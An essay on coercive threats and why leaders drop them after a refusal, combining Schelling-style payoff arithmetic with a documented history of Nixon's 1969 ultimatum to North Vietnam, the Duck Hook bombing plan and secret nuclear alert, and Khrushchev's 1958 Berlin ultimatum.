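# Why leaders drop coercive threats when the other side refuses, and what follows for agents that cannot

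## What it means to make a threat and then drop it

A coercive threat is a statement that harm will follow unless someone does something or stops doing something. Governments, like strikers and kidnappers, make such threats hoping to get their way without a fight. A threat with a stated demand and a deadline is an ultimatum. Sometimes the other side lets the deadline pass and the leader does not carry out the threat. From 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines for a change in the status of West Berlin and let them lapse. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave North Vietnam until 1 November to make concessions, but did not strike when the deadline passed. Related cases include Barack Obama's "red line" over Syrian chemical weapons and the American threats against Iran in 2026. Historians and political scientists disagree about why leaders hold back. Strategists have also asked, since the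 1950s, what would change if the threatener could not hold back.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he separated threats that keep an adversary from starting something (deterrence) from threats that make an adversary act, which he called "compellence". Telling someone to stop what he is already doing, such as occupying an island or arming rebels, works mostly like compellence. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, criticizes the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson for setting no deadline during the Cuban missile crisis. Stevenson told the Soviets that he would wait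 for their answer until hell froze over, which would have suited them because they needed time to get the missiles working.

Compellence also changes who has to act. Someone who has laid a minefield can wait, and the intruder takes the fatal step. The target of an ultimatum can refuse by carrying on as before, and when the deadline passes, the threatener has to start the violence to carry out the threat.

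A refusal is simply a target's failure to meet the demand by the deadline. The threat may not have been a bluff, though people often describe refusal as "calling the bluff." A bluff is a threat that the threatener never intended to carry out. A leader can also mean a threat when he makes it and change his mind when the day comes, and Schelling remarked that nations have done both. Both are dropped threats, meaning that the threatener does not carry them out as announced after a refusal, and they look much the same from outside.

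Even the person making a threat may not know whether it is a bluff. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a house buyer who feels resolved not to go above a certain price because he is sure the seller will give way. If the seller does, the buyer can say afterwards that he was not fooling, though he may never have known what he would do had the seller held out. Announcing a threat can also help create the intention to carry it out. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. Schelling thought that this statement, even if it was pure rhetoric, must have made such a strike somewhat more likely, because officials would have taken it as policy.

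### The threat game in numbers

Suppose one government demands a strip of land from another, and the land is worth 10 to each of them. If the threatener punished a refusal, the target would lose 12 and the threatener 4, in lives, money, allies' goodwill or whatever else they care about. The scores below are changes from the situation before the threat. The last column includes a reputation worth 6, which the threatener loses if it backs down.

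| What happens | Target | Threatener | Threatener with a reputation of 6 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Target refuses, threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −12 | −4 | −4 |

If we ignore reputation for now, a threatener whose target has refused ends at 0 if it stops and at −4 if it punishes. Punishing would make the target 12 worse off, but the target would still hold the land, so the threatener does better to stop. A target who can work this out expects to end at 0 by refusing and at −10 by giving in, so it refuses and the threat fails. The threatener has no incentive to carry out the act, either before the refusal or after it, and Schelling put this problem at the centre of the subject.

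Real targets are seldom so sure. Let *p* be the probability the target assigns to being punished, which is what credibility means. The target loses 12*p* on average by refusing and a certain 10 by giving in, so it gives in only if *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%. This threshold is always the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the punishment. Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called it the critical risk in a series of public lectures in Boston in March 1959. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates it with a victim who would lose 20 by complying and 100 from the punishment, and who should therefore comply once the chance of punishment passes one in five.

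A threat of a bigger punishment can thus work even if the target thinks it less likely to be carried out. If the threatener could inflict 40 instead of 12, a 25% chance of punishment would be enough. Schelling therefore held that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. That happens easily, though, because an act that hurts the target more usually hurts the threatener more too, and the target knows it.

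Now suppose the land and weapons stay the same, but backing down damages the threatener's reputation. After a refusal, the threatener gets −6 if it drops the threat and −4 if it carries it out, so it punishes. The target foresees this and hands over the land, because it gets −10 if it gives in and −12 if it is punished. The threatener gains 10 without having to carry out the threat.

The reputation has to be worth more than 4 for this to work. At 3, the threatener would still back down after a refusal, so the target would still refuse, and the threatener would finish at −3, worse off than if it had made no threat. But a large reputation can also hurt the threatener if it underestimates how much the target values the land. If the land is worth 15 to the target, the target will refuse even when punishment is certain, and the threatener will lose 4 by carrying out a threat that has already failed.

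Schelling traced such a reputation to the threatener's other dealings, present and future. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it will soon face the same kind of dispute again. A leader who drops a threat may also lose support at home among voters who dislike seeing a leader back down.

We can also use the numbers to separate a bluff more clearly from a sincere threat that a leader later abandons. A bluffer knows from the start that backing down will hurt him less than punishing. A sincere threatener expects the opposite, say a harm of 6 from backing down and 4 from punishing, but finds by the deadline that punishing would do him a harm of 8, or that fewer people are watching than he thought. At the deadline both leaders expect backing down to hurt less, so they differ only in what they believed when they announced the threat.

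### Ways of making the threat believable

Schelling's main remedy was for the threatener to give up its freedom to back down. Anything that makes backing down harmful to the threatener or impossible is a commitment device. In his simplest example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. He loses $5,000 if he pays more, and he shows the seller the bet. Going higher would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

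Governments have cruder versions. Chiang Kai-shek put many of his best troops on the island of Quemoy, where they could hardly escape under fire, which made it plain that he would have to defend it. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to treat any order to stop resisting an invader as false. Slantchev calculates what such a step can be worth in a small crisis game, where the payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for backing down and −5 to each side for a clash. If both sides can still back down, each escalates one time in five and gets −0.2 on average. If one side first makes it impossible for itself to back down, and the other sees this, the other backs down and the first gets 1.

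Commitment devices work only if the target can see the commitment and the commitment has no gaps. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers chose to read their obligations to the city as not requiring force. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had counted on this. The devices also suit deterrence better than ultimatums. Burning the bridge behind an army shows that it will stand and fight, but not that it will attack by a deadline. To show that, the threatener has to be already moving and unable to stop, like a driver who has picked up too much speed. Few governments can arrange this, so most ultimatums rest on words and reputation.

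Leaders can avoid having to drop a threat by dividing it into small steps, each of which they would be willing to carry out. In June 1945 French troops occupied a corner of northern Italy against Allied wishes and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Harry Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until the troops left.

Another way to divide a threat is to threaten a risk of disaster instead of a certain one. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) has a chapter on this called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". An essay from the History News Network illustrates it with two people on a cliff. One wins a prize if the other gives in, and the only way to apply pressure is to threaten to drag both over the edge. Nobody would believe a threat to jump, but one of them can dance closer and closer to the edge, and then only has to show more willingness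 than the other to risk an accident. Suppose the threatener would lose 40 in a disaster and the target 120. No sane leader would choose that disaster over land worth 10. But a one-in-ten risk of it means an average loss of 4 for the threatener and 12 for the target, which is the punishment in the table. Schelling saw the Western garrison in Berlin this way. If the Soviets attacked it, the West would start a process that could "quickly get out of hand".

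The last remedy is to seem mad. Schelling observed in 1956 that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. In a lecture on 10 March 1959, printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Ellsberg gave four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt you: bind yourself irrevocably, stake something you would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. He added that Hitler appeared irrational because he was. Another lecture in the series was titled "The Political Uses of Madness". According to Casselman, Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures in a Harvard seminar run by Henry Kissinger. Ten years later, Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser when Nixon tried a similar approach on North Vietnam.

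The critical risk shows why this idea grew up alongside nuclear weapons. To extract land worth 10 with a punishment of 12, the threatener must persuade the target that it is very probably unhinged. With a punishment of 1,000, the target only has to believe there is a little over a 1% chance of that. Schelling still doubted the idea, at least for his own country. Khrushchev might shout at an American visitor that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", but a government that has to look responsible to its allies "can hardly cultivate forever the appearance of impetuosity".

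### How a refused threat ends

Schelling pointed out that after the target refuses, but before the threatener punishes it, both sides would like to undo the commitment. They disagree about how, because each way of doing so has different consequences for them. The threatener needs an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of its original words that the other side will also accept. Without one, nobody will believe its next threat. Such standoffs can end in six ways.

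- Carried out: the threatener does substantially what it announced. Only this ending is not a dropped threat.
- Postponed: the demand stands, and the threatener sets a new date or says that the time has not yet come.
- Reduced: the threatener inflicts the same kind of punishment on a smaller scale.
- Replaced by another act: the threatener does something of a different kind, such as imposing sanctions or putting forces on alert where it had promised bombing.
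- Traded for a partial concession: the target gives some of what the threatener wanted, and the threatener treats it as enough.
- Dropped in silence: the date passes, and the threatener stops mentioning it.

A single threat can pass through several of these, most often a postponement or two and then something else, and the last one counts. The trade can suit both sides even when the reputation at stake is large. In the game above, a threatener who accepts land worth 3 and loses its whole reputation of 6 ends at −3, which is better than the −4 it would get by punishing. The target gives up 3 and avoids losing 12.

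### Why the record is skewed

The dropped threats recorded in history books are an unrepresentative sample of threats, because successful threats don't have to be carried out. Schelling noted that the more certain the punishment is, the less often anyone has to inflict it. One of Ellsberg's examples was a New York bank teller who, in December 1958, read a note saying that the old lady at his window had a glass of acid. He gave her $3,420, so he did not find out whether she would have thrown it.

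An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a count. Suppose 100 leaders each issue an ultimatum, and 60 of them would carry it out. Targets can partly tell which leaders those are, and give in to 50 of the 60 but only 10 of the other 40. That leaves 40 refusals, and leaders drop the threat in 30 of them. A historian who studies only the refusals will find leaders backing down three times in four, although most of the leaders who made threats would have carried them out.

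Secret threats are easier to drop, because a leader's reputation is at stake only when an audience knows both the threat and the outcome. A threat passed privately through an ambassador can lapse without anyone noticing, and neither government has much reason to write about it. So the public record probably leaves out many of the threats that were easiest to drop.

Theory can also bias accounts of cases that historians know well. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (*International Politics*, 2006) argues that Schelling's reliance on microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook led him to misrepresent the confrontations in Cuba and Vietnam, which he used to justify his approach. This criticism does not affect the arithmetic of the game, but it is a reason to check each case against the documents before fitting numbers to it.

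Leaders' later accounts are unreliable evidence of whether they meant a threat. A leader who bluffed has a strong reason to say he meant it, so that people will believe the next threat he or his successor makes. One who meant it but gave up may prefer to say that the other side had conceded enough. Minutes and orders from before the deadline are better evidence than memoirs. Troop movements are weaker evidence than they look, since a bluffer would order them too.

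## Nixon's 1969 ultimatum to North Vietnam and the Duck Hook plan

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, more than half a million American troops were in South Vietnam and the peace talks in Paris were making no progress. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its army from the South as the Americans left, and to leave the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu, in office. North Vietnam wanted the Americans to leave unconditionally and Thieu to be removed from office. In *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*, a collection of declassified papers with commentary, Burr and Kimball (2015) argue that Nixon and Kissinger would have settled for Thieu's government lasting two to five years after both armies had left.

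Nixon also believed that a threat had ended an American war before. He had been vice-president under Dwight Eisenhower, who held that a nuclear warning to China, sent through India's prime minister, had helped decisively to stop the Korean War in 1953. When State Department staff checked Eisenhower's account for Lyndon Johnson's administration in 1965, they found no record of so specific a warning. Eisenhower's secretary of state had told the Indians only that the United States "would probably make stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion" if the armistice talks failed. Burr and Kimball doubt that the warnings had much effect on Mao Zedong.

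During the 1968 campaign, Nixon told H. R. Haldeman, his future chief of staff, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Krepon (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*, quotes the conversation from Haldeman's memoirs. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". His people would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Appearing irrational was the last of the methods that Ellsberg had listed ten years earlier. Haldeman published his account in 1978, but an earlier document supports it. In August 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy and might go much further.

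### The warnings

Nixon's first threats were indirect signals rather than explicit warnings. In February 1969 planners working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed moves, real or feigned, that would make Hanoi fear a new attack. One was to send experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the Far East while a diplomat hinted at a "technical escalation" of the war. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, forwarded the list to Kissinger and added that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its chances of success. In April Nixon ordered the Navy to practise laying mines in the Philippines and the Gulf of Tonkin, so that Hanoi would expect the United States to mine Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The feint won no concessions from Hanoi, but it worried two Senate investigators, who discovered that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines and reported this to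 the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

Nixon sent the ultimatum through Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman with contacts in Hanoi. When they met on 15 July, Nixon gave him a letter for the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, and a spoken warning to pass on. Nixon hoped for a positive outcome in Paris by 1 November, a year after Johnson stopped bombing the North. Otherwise, he would "have recourse to measures of great consequence and force". Hanoi refused Sainteny a visa, so he promised to give the letter to Mai Van Bo, a North Vietnamese diplomat in Paris. In a note published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Sainteny said he would also tell Bo that Kissinger was coming to Paris on 4 August and wanted to learn Hanoi's reaction.

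Kissinger met Bo and Xuan Thuy, the head of North Vietnam's delegation, at Sainteny's home. According to the American record, a *Memorandum of Conversation* (1969) that the State Department later printed, he read from notes Nixon had approved. He told them that without major progress by 1 November, the United States would be compelled, with great reluctance, "to take measures of the greatest consequences". He added that Hanoi was trying to make this "Mr. Nixon's War", which was unwise because if it was Nixon's war "he cannot afford not to win it".

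Kissinger left both the threat and the demand vague. He did not say what the measures would be, and when Thuy asked what had to happen by November, he said only that there must be an understanding by then about when all the troops would leave. He also offered rewards in advance, saying that before the deadline the United States would withdraw more than the 25,000 troops it had already taken out and cut its B-52 and tactical air operations by 10%. Thuy asked how that fitted with the demand to settle everything by November. Kissinger said it was a sign of goodwill and that no further concessions would follow.

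Thuy did not mention the threat in his answer. He said his side preferred peace but would have to keep fighting if the war went on or expanded, and was determined to do so. He repeated that American troops must leave unconditionally and that Thieu and two colleagues must go, after which a provisional coalition would organize elections.

Kissinger came away pleased. He told Nixon by telephone the next day that he had "laid down deadline on them very hard", and that the other side had pulled back each time he spoke of a test of strength. He now put the chances of success at one in three or four, up from one in ten. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the American delegation in Paris, was less hopeful after reading the same record. He pointed out that Thuy had mentioned 1 November only to ask what would happen before it, and that Thuy could not know what the threats meant. Lodge thought Hanoi might try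 to ward off the punishment with tactical moves, such as negotiating more actively while giving nothing away. It might judge that the Americans were bluffing and wait for the deadline to find out. Or it might dare them to act, believing that they could not sustain a wider war, and accept heavy losses for a short time.

August and September passed without a North Vietnamese concession. Ho Chi Minh died in early September. On 16 September Nixon announced a further withdrawal, which would bring the total reduction to about 60,000 troops by mid-December. This made a threat to expand the war harder to believe. In a telephone call the evening before the announcement, Kissinger had told him that a cleverer opponent would offer just enough to "stall us past our deadline".

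Nixon tried once more, this time through Moscow, which supplied Hanoi with arms. On 27 September Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Nixon telephoned during the meeting, as planned. Kissinger then said the president had told him the train "had just left the station and was now headed down the track". Dobrynin said he hoped it was an airplane, which would leave some room to manoeuvre. Kissinger replied that the president chose his words carefully and meant a train. The message implied that Nixon could no longer stop, like Schelling's driver who has picked up too much speed, but Nixon had not yet approved any plan.

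That afternoon the two men discussed Dobrynin's visit by telephone. Nixon asked whether the strike could come before 15 October, the date of the first big antiwar demonstration, because he did not want to seem to be reacting to unrest at home. Kissinger said it could but advised against it. He said there was perhaps a 10% chance that Hanoi wanted to make an offer, and that an attack before the deadline would look like a trick. The notes of this call, published by the State Department, are good evidence that the ultimatum was not a bluff at that point, because Nixon was speaking privately to the man who ran the planning and wanted to strike early.

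### What the planners had in mind

Kissinger had ordered a plan by early July. The Navy finished the first version on 20 July. It was about 50 pages long and covered only the mining of Haiphong, with options for one, two or three aircraft carriers. Its codename, Duck Hook, probably comes from golf. Kissinger and his aides decided that mines alone would not be enough, and in September he set up a small committee, the "September Group", to design something larger. He told its members that he refused to believe "a little fourth-rate power like North Vietnam" had no breaking point, and told them to examine "a savage, decisive blow".

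*Vietnam Contingency Planning*, an early paper dated 13 September and included in the National Security Archive's documents, proposed a series of separate attacks, each more intense than the last, to achieve the greatest possible political, military and psychological shock. Four days later Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, commented that the first attack should be as tough as possible because each later one would be harder to defend at home. He also questioned the value of sending ground troops into the North and of bombing its dikes.

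By 2 October Kissinger's staff had a long report ready for Nixon. They had first looked for targets that would weaken Hanoi's forces in the South but concluded that this was not feasible. They instead proposed to damage North Vietnam "as a society" until its leaders preferred a compromise. They also wanted to avoid any sign that the United States meant to destroy the country or its government, because that might bring in China or the Soviet Union.

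The attack would come in bursts of about four days, with a pause after each for Hanoi to respond. In the sample version, the first burst would begin with aircraft mining the six deep-water ports. Aircraft would also destroy or neutralize the air force of about 120 jets, six power stations and five major storage sites, and hit five transport targets, three of them connected with the railway to China. If Hanoi held out, a second burst would hit key facilities around Hanoi and Haiphong, widen the attack on the routes to China, and breach the levees that protect densely settled farmland in the Red River Delta from flooding. Nixon assumed in 1972 that bombing the dikes would kill more civilians than a nuclear bomb on another target.

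The planners did not promise success. Aircraft could lay the mines in about an hour on 80% of days in November and December, but in November the weather would suit bombing key bridges only about one day in four. Up to 5% of the aircraft might be lost. The planners expected "extremely tough resistance" from Hanoi. They saw no better than an even chance that the Soviets would put serious pressure on Hanoi if it stayed intransigent. They warned that the United States must be ready to "spill Soviet blood" and to damage Soviet ships.

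Nixon could stop after any burst, so the threat was divisible in the way Schelling recommended. Lake and another aide, Roger Morris, disliked that freedom. In a memo of 29 September they told Captain Rembrandt Robinson, the naval officer drafting the plan, that the operation must be "brutal and sustainable" and that the president had to decide beforehand "the fateful question of how far we will go". In a short letter to Nixon drafted for the 2 October report, Lake and Kissinger likewise advised him to attack only if he was firmly resolved to do whatever success required.

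A military planning group in Saigon, working for the Joint Chiefs under the codename Pruning Knife, designed a separate attack with mainly military aims. Its first phase needed five days of full operations, which November weather would stretch to between 9 and 21 days. Kissinger's staff objected that such a long phase would lose the shock of a sudden blow. They also objected to the targets in central Hanoi, including the Ministry of Defence, because striking them would kill many civilians and suggest that Washington wanted to destroy the regime.

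### How far the nuclear planning went

Lake and Morris's memo to Robinson was one of two papers that made news in 2006. It did so because of one example, that the president could not face the issue of tactical nuclear weapons "in the midst of the exercise". The other paper was the 2 October report, whose last attachment is a list of open questions that includes "Should we be prepared to use nuclear weapons?" The military plan attached to the same report does not mention nuclear weapons. Burr and Kimball (2006), in *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal*, concluded that the two papers could not settle whether Nixon or Kissinger had asked for a nuclear plan. The papers did show that some of Kissinger's aides thought military planners should consider using nuclear weapons.

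By 2015 the two historians also had the 13 September paper, in which the drafters went further. They listed steps the president might choose, including the "clean nuclear interdiction" of three passes between North Vietnam and Laos. "Clean" very likely meant a low-yield bomb exploded in the air to limit fallout. A later step was a nuclear attack on two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. Lake raised questions about the proposal at the time, including what precedent it would set.

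The documents show that staff proposed nuclear strikes as options in mid-September and still treated the question as open on 2 October. No paper shows Nixon or Kissinger approving such a strike. Records of the September Group's discussions are in Kissinger's papers, which he closed to most researchers until five years after his death. Nixon may not have read the 2 October report. The State Department's official volume of documents, *Vietnam, January 1969–July 1970*, states that he did not see the long covering memorandum. Burr and Kimball think Kissinger may have sent a shorter one with the report and most likely briefed Nixon in any case.

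Later recollections do not settle the question either. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, Kissinger told an aide that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but did not rule out a "nuclear device" to block a railway pass to China if nothing else would. Morris said that he had seen plans for nuclear air bursts at two or more sites. Charles Colson, a presidential aide outside the group, claimed Haldeman had told him that Kissinger had lobbied for nuclear options. Lake told Kimball in 2005 that he did not remember any nuclear planning, though he must have heard something to have mentioned it. Laird called the idea "laughable" but recalled that for Kissinger nothing was out of consideration. Krepon, reviewing Burr and Kimball's book on the episode, found ample evidence in it that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to frighten people with nuclear weapons and none that they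 seriously meant to use them. That is a fair reading of the surviving evidence, though the paper of 13 September shows that their staff had begun to identify nuclear targets.

### When Nixon called it off

Burr and Kimball date the cancellation of Duck Hook to between 2 and 6 October. Kissinger's memoirs suggest a later date. According to the State Department's editors, he recalled advising Nixon on 17 October to defer the plan until he could assess how many troops North Vietnam would send south during the rest of the year. Some accounts give 1 November, the day the ultimatum expired.

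Several papers from the days after 6 October cast doubt on the earliest date for Nixon's decision. On 8 October Laird sent Nixon a long critique of Pruning Knife, and Burr and Kimball themselves describe Nixon as still making up his mind when it arrived. On 11 October Nixon met Laird and the Joint Chiefs to discuss the plan. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger then told Laird that the president wanted a plan for a three-day retaliatory campaign, in addition to those the Chiefs were preparing as a result of the meeting. Nixon probably would not have asked for this if he had ruled out bombing altogether, but he might well have wanted something in reserve if he had given up only the November strike.

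Nixon probably lost his resolve to strike on schedule in the first days of October and shelved the plan around 17 October. The first date rests on the historians' reconstruction and the second on a participant's memoirs, since neither source contains an order from Nixon cancelling the attack. The date of 1 November, when Hanoi's refusal became final and the threat lapsed, is the least plausible because the alert that replaced the strike had already ended.

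### The secret alert

Nixon did not want to let the ultimatum lapse without acting. By Burr and Kimball's account, he feared that the communists would take his failure to strike for weakness. Instead of striking, he ordered a worldwide alert of American forces, including nuclear bombers, called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. The idea had been in the Duck Hook papers for months. A memo that Kissinger gave Nixon in late July or early August suggested putting the Pacific and strategic air forces on higher alert when the mining began, and one of the open questions of 2 October was whether to alert strategic forces. The alert was thus originally meant to accompany the attack, but Nixon now used it alone.

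On 9 October Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told the Pentagon that the White House wanted the military to show the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, instructed his commanders that their actions should be "discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening". The official alert level, known as DEFCON, did not change.

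The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. Strategic Air Command stopped training flights to keep more bombers ready on the ground, resumed them on 18 October, and stopped them again from 25 October. From 27 to 30 October it kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air over Alaska as a show of force. The Navy moved aircraft carriers in the Atlantic, sent destroyers into the Gulf of Aden, and followed Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong. On 20 October the destroyer *Orleck* intercepted one, the *Svirsk*, and filmed its crew from a small drone as they watched.

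The alert could have gone badly wrong because the Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, a yearly exercise in which commanders around the world rehearsed the orders for nuclear war. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets would intercept a practice order to fire while real bombers were standing ready. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

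The alert achieved nothing that Nixon wanted. Neither Moscow nor Hanoi changed its position before the deadline. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute concern among the Soviets. The only Soviet move described in the declassified parts of its report is that some ships in the Red Sea reversed course on 21 October. Burr and Kimball found no evidence in Soviet memoirs that the leadership knew of the alert. Krepon, however, writes that Moscow noticed and responded in a low-key way, and that Dobrynin, when he met Nixon during the alert, correctly took the mixed messages for a bluff. China put its own forces on alert, in response either to the Americans or to whatever the Soviets were doing about them.

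### What the alert was for

Historians disagree about whether the alert was about Vietnam. Burr and Kimball think Nixon wanted to jar the Soviets into pressing Hanoi for concessions, perhaps by making the alert look like the opening of Duck Hook or a precaution against a Soviet response to it. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reached a similar view in "The Madman Nuclear Alert" (2003). A rival explanation is that the alert was meant to warn the Soviet Union, then in a border conflict with China, not to strike Chinese nuclear sites. American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering such a strike. Kissinger's memoirs do not mention the alert, unless he was referring to it when he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China.

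The State Department's historians, who had access to the full classified record, described both explanations but found no definitive explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports their conclusion along with a letter that Wheeler wrote to Laird on 6 November, a week after the alert ended. Wheeler said he could not judge the alert's success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". This letter is hard to reconcile with Krepon's claim that Wheeler quickly learned the reasons for the alert.

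More evidence supports the Vietnam explanation. The White House's instructions of 9 October referred to 1 November, which was Hanoi's deadline and had no known significance in the Sino-Soviet dispute. Kissinger and Haig insisted on shadowing ships bound for Haiphong after Wheeler had dropped the idea to save money. The White House filed the intelligence reports on Soviet reactions with its papers on Pruning Knife. Haig recalled in 2006 that the alert followed Kissinger's meeting with Dobrynin on 27 September, the results of which had angered Nixon. The alert could still have had both purposes, and if Nixon wanted the Soviets to worry about him in general, he may not have chosen between them. But Wheeler, the country's highest-ranking officer, could not work out what the signal meant, so Moscow was unlikely to learn from it what to do.

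The alert is an example of a leader dropping a threat and taking another action instead. It is an unusual one, because Nixon had addressed the ultimatum to North Vietnam but aimed the alert mainly at the Soviet Union. According to the record of a meeting in Paris on 4 December 1972, Hanoi's chief negotiator, Le Duc Tho, told Kissinger that his side sometimes thought the Americans would use atomic weapons, because Nixon had proposed it as vice-president during the French war in Vietnam. He estimated that the country had already taken the equivalent of 600 atomic bombs. He said that if his generation did not reach its goal, its children would continue, and "we will not submit and reconcile ourselves to being slaves".

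A negotiator would say this whether or not he believed it. But if Tho meant it, the madman strategy could not have worked. Nixon was trying to make Hanoi think a terrible punishment was more likely, and Tho's answer implies that Hanoi already thought it possible. A government that would rather suffer the punishment than give in has a critical risk above 100%, and no display of madness can push the probability that high.

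### The reasons on record

The sources name at least seven reasons for dropping the strike. Burr and Kimball give the first six, and the seventh is Kissinger's own.

- Laird and the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposed escalation. In his critique of 8 October Laird told Nixon that the Joint Chiefs' plan would not bring decisive results, that it could cost more than 100 aircraft, and that many North Vietnamese civilians would die.
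- Nixon doubted that he could hold public support for the three to six months that the operation might take.
- Antiwar demonstrations planned for 15 October and 13–15 November fell on either side of the attack, and might grow because of it and weaken its effect on Hanoi.
- Hanoi had not budged in the face of the threats Nixon had made since July.
- The Soviet Union had not put pressure on Hanoi, which made it less likely that bombing would lead to a settlement.
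- Fighting in the South had slackened. Nixon could take this as a sign that Vietnamization, the policy of handing the war over to South Vietnam's army, was working and offered him another way out.
- Kissinger wanted to see how many troops Hanoi sent south before the end of the year.

Documents from the time support some of these explanations better than others. Laird's objections are in his memo, and Nixon's worry about the demonstrations is in the notes of his call with Kissinger on 27 September, although on that day it made him want to attack sooner. Kissinger's point about infiltration comes from memoirs he published a decade later. Burr and Kimball also think that one or more of the considerations that make up the nuclear taboo held Nixon and Kissinger back from using nuclear weapons. That would explain why they did not adopt the options of 13 September, but the attack they shelved in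 October was conventional, as far as the plan of 2 October shows.

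## First explanation: carrying out the threat had stopped being worth it

Most of the recorded reasons for shelving Duck Hook concern the bombing's likely benefits and drawbacks. The first general explanation of dropped threats builds on reasons of this kind. A leader makes a threat to get something. When the target refuses, the threat has failed, and the leader has to judge the punishment again by what it would achieve now, what harm it would do and what he could do instead. If it no longer looks worthwhile, he drops it. Going ahead only because he had said he would might kill thousands of people for nothing. Breaking his word also does harm, but he has to weigh that along with the other drawbacks of each option.

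The leader also learns from the refusal. In the threat game, punishing always left the threatener 4 worse off because the target kept the land. Real threateners usually hope the target will give in once the punishment starts, which is why Kissinger's staff put pauses between the bursts of bombing. Suppose the land is still worth 10, and that some targets are brittle and would hand it over after the first blow, while others are tough and never would. The threatener thinks 60% of targets are brittle. If he punished without warning, he would gain 6 on average from the land and lose 4 from punishing, a net gain of 2, so his threat is sincere.

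He makes the threat, and 45 of the 60 brittle targets give in at once. The other 15 refuse, and so do all 40 tough ones. After a refusal, the chance that he is facing a brittle target is then 15 in 55, or 27%. By punishing now, he would gain 2.7 on average and still lose 4, so he should stop. His weapons and wishes have not changed, but he has learned that this target is probably tough. The threat was still worth making, because it succeeds 45 times in 100 and so brings him 4.5 on average, more than the 2 he would have got by punishing straight away.

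### The sum in 1969

Four of the reasons that Burr and Kimball give for Nixon's decision fit this reasoning. Hanoi's defiance made it less likely that bombing would force it to give in, and the lack of Soviet pressure on Hanoi made a settlement less likely too. The operation might take three to six months, which looked long to a president unsure of public support. Finally, the threatener in the example gets nothing if he stops, but the apparent progress of Vietnamization meant that Nixon could stop and still hope for a tolerable end to the war, so bombing was worth it only if he expected more from it than that.

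The dates fit this explanation less well. By 27 September Nixon knew that neither Hanoi nor Moscow had moved, and he still asked Kissinger whether the attack could come early, so the refusal was not enough by itself to change his mind. He gave up the plan within about three weeks. Two papers from those weeks could have lowered his hopes, but he may not have read his staff's report of 2 October, and Laird's critique came too late if he had already lost his resolve by 6 October, as Burr and Kimball think. The explanation works best for 1969 if Nixon changed his mind because he found out what the operation would involve, since he seems to have learned little new about Hanoi in those weeks.

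### Khrushchev's first Berlin deadline

The Soviet records on Berlin allow a closer look at a leader's reasoning. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1958 that zone had become East Germany, which the Western powers did not recognize. They kept garrisons in West Berlin and reached them by routes the Soviets controlled. East Germans could leave for the West through Berlin, and growing numbers of skilled workers and professionals did.

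On 10 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that he would hand over Soviet functions in Berlin to the East Germans. A diplomatic note on 27 November turned this into an ultimatum, giving the Western powers six months to demilitarize West Berlin and declare it a "free city" (German History in Documents and Images, *The Berlin Ultimatum (November 27, 1958)*, 1958). If they refused, Khrushchev would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes. The West would then have to deal with a government it did not recognize or force its way through.

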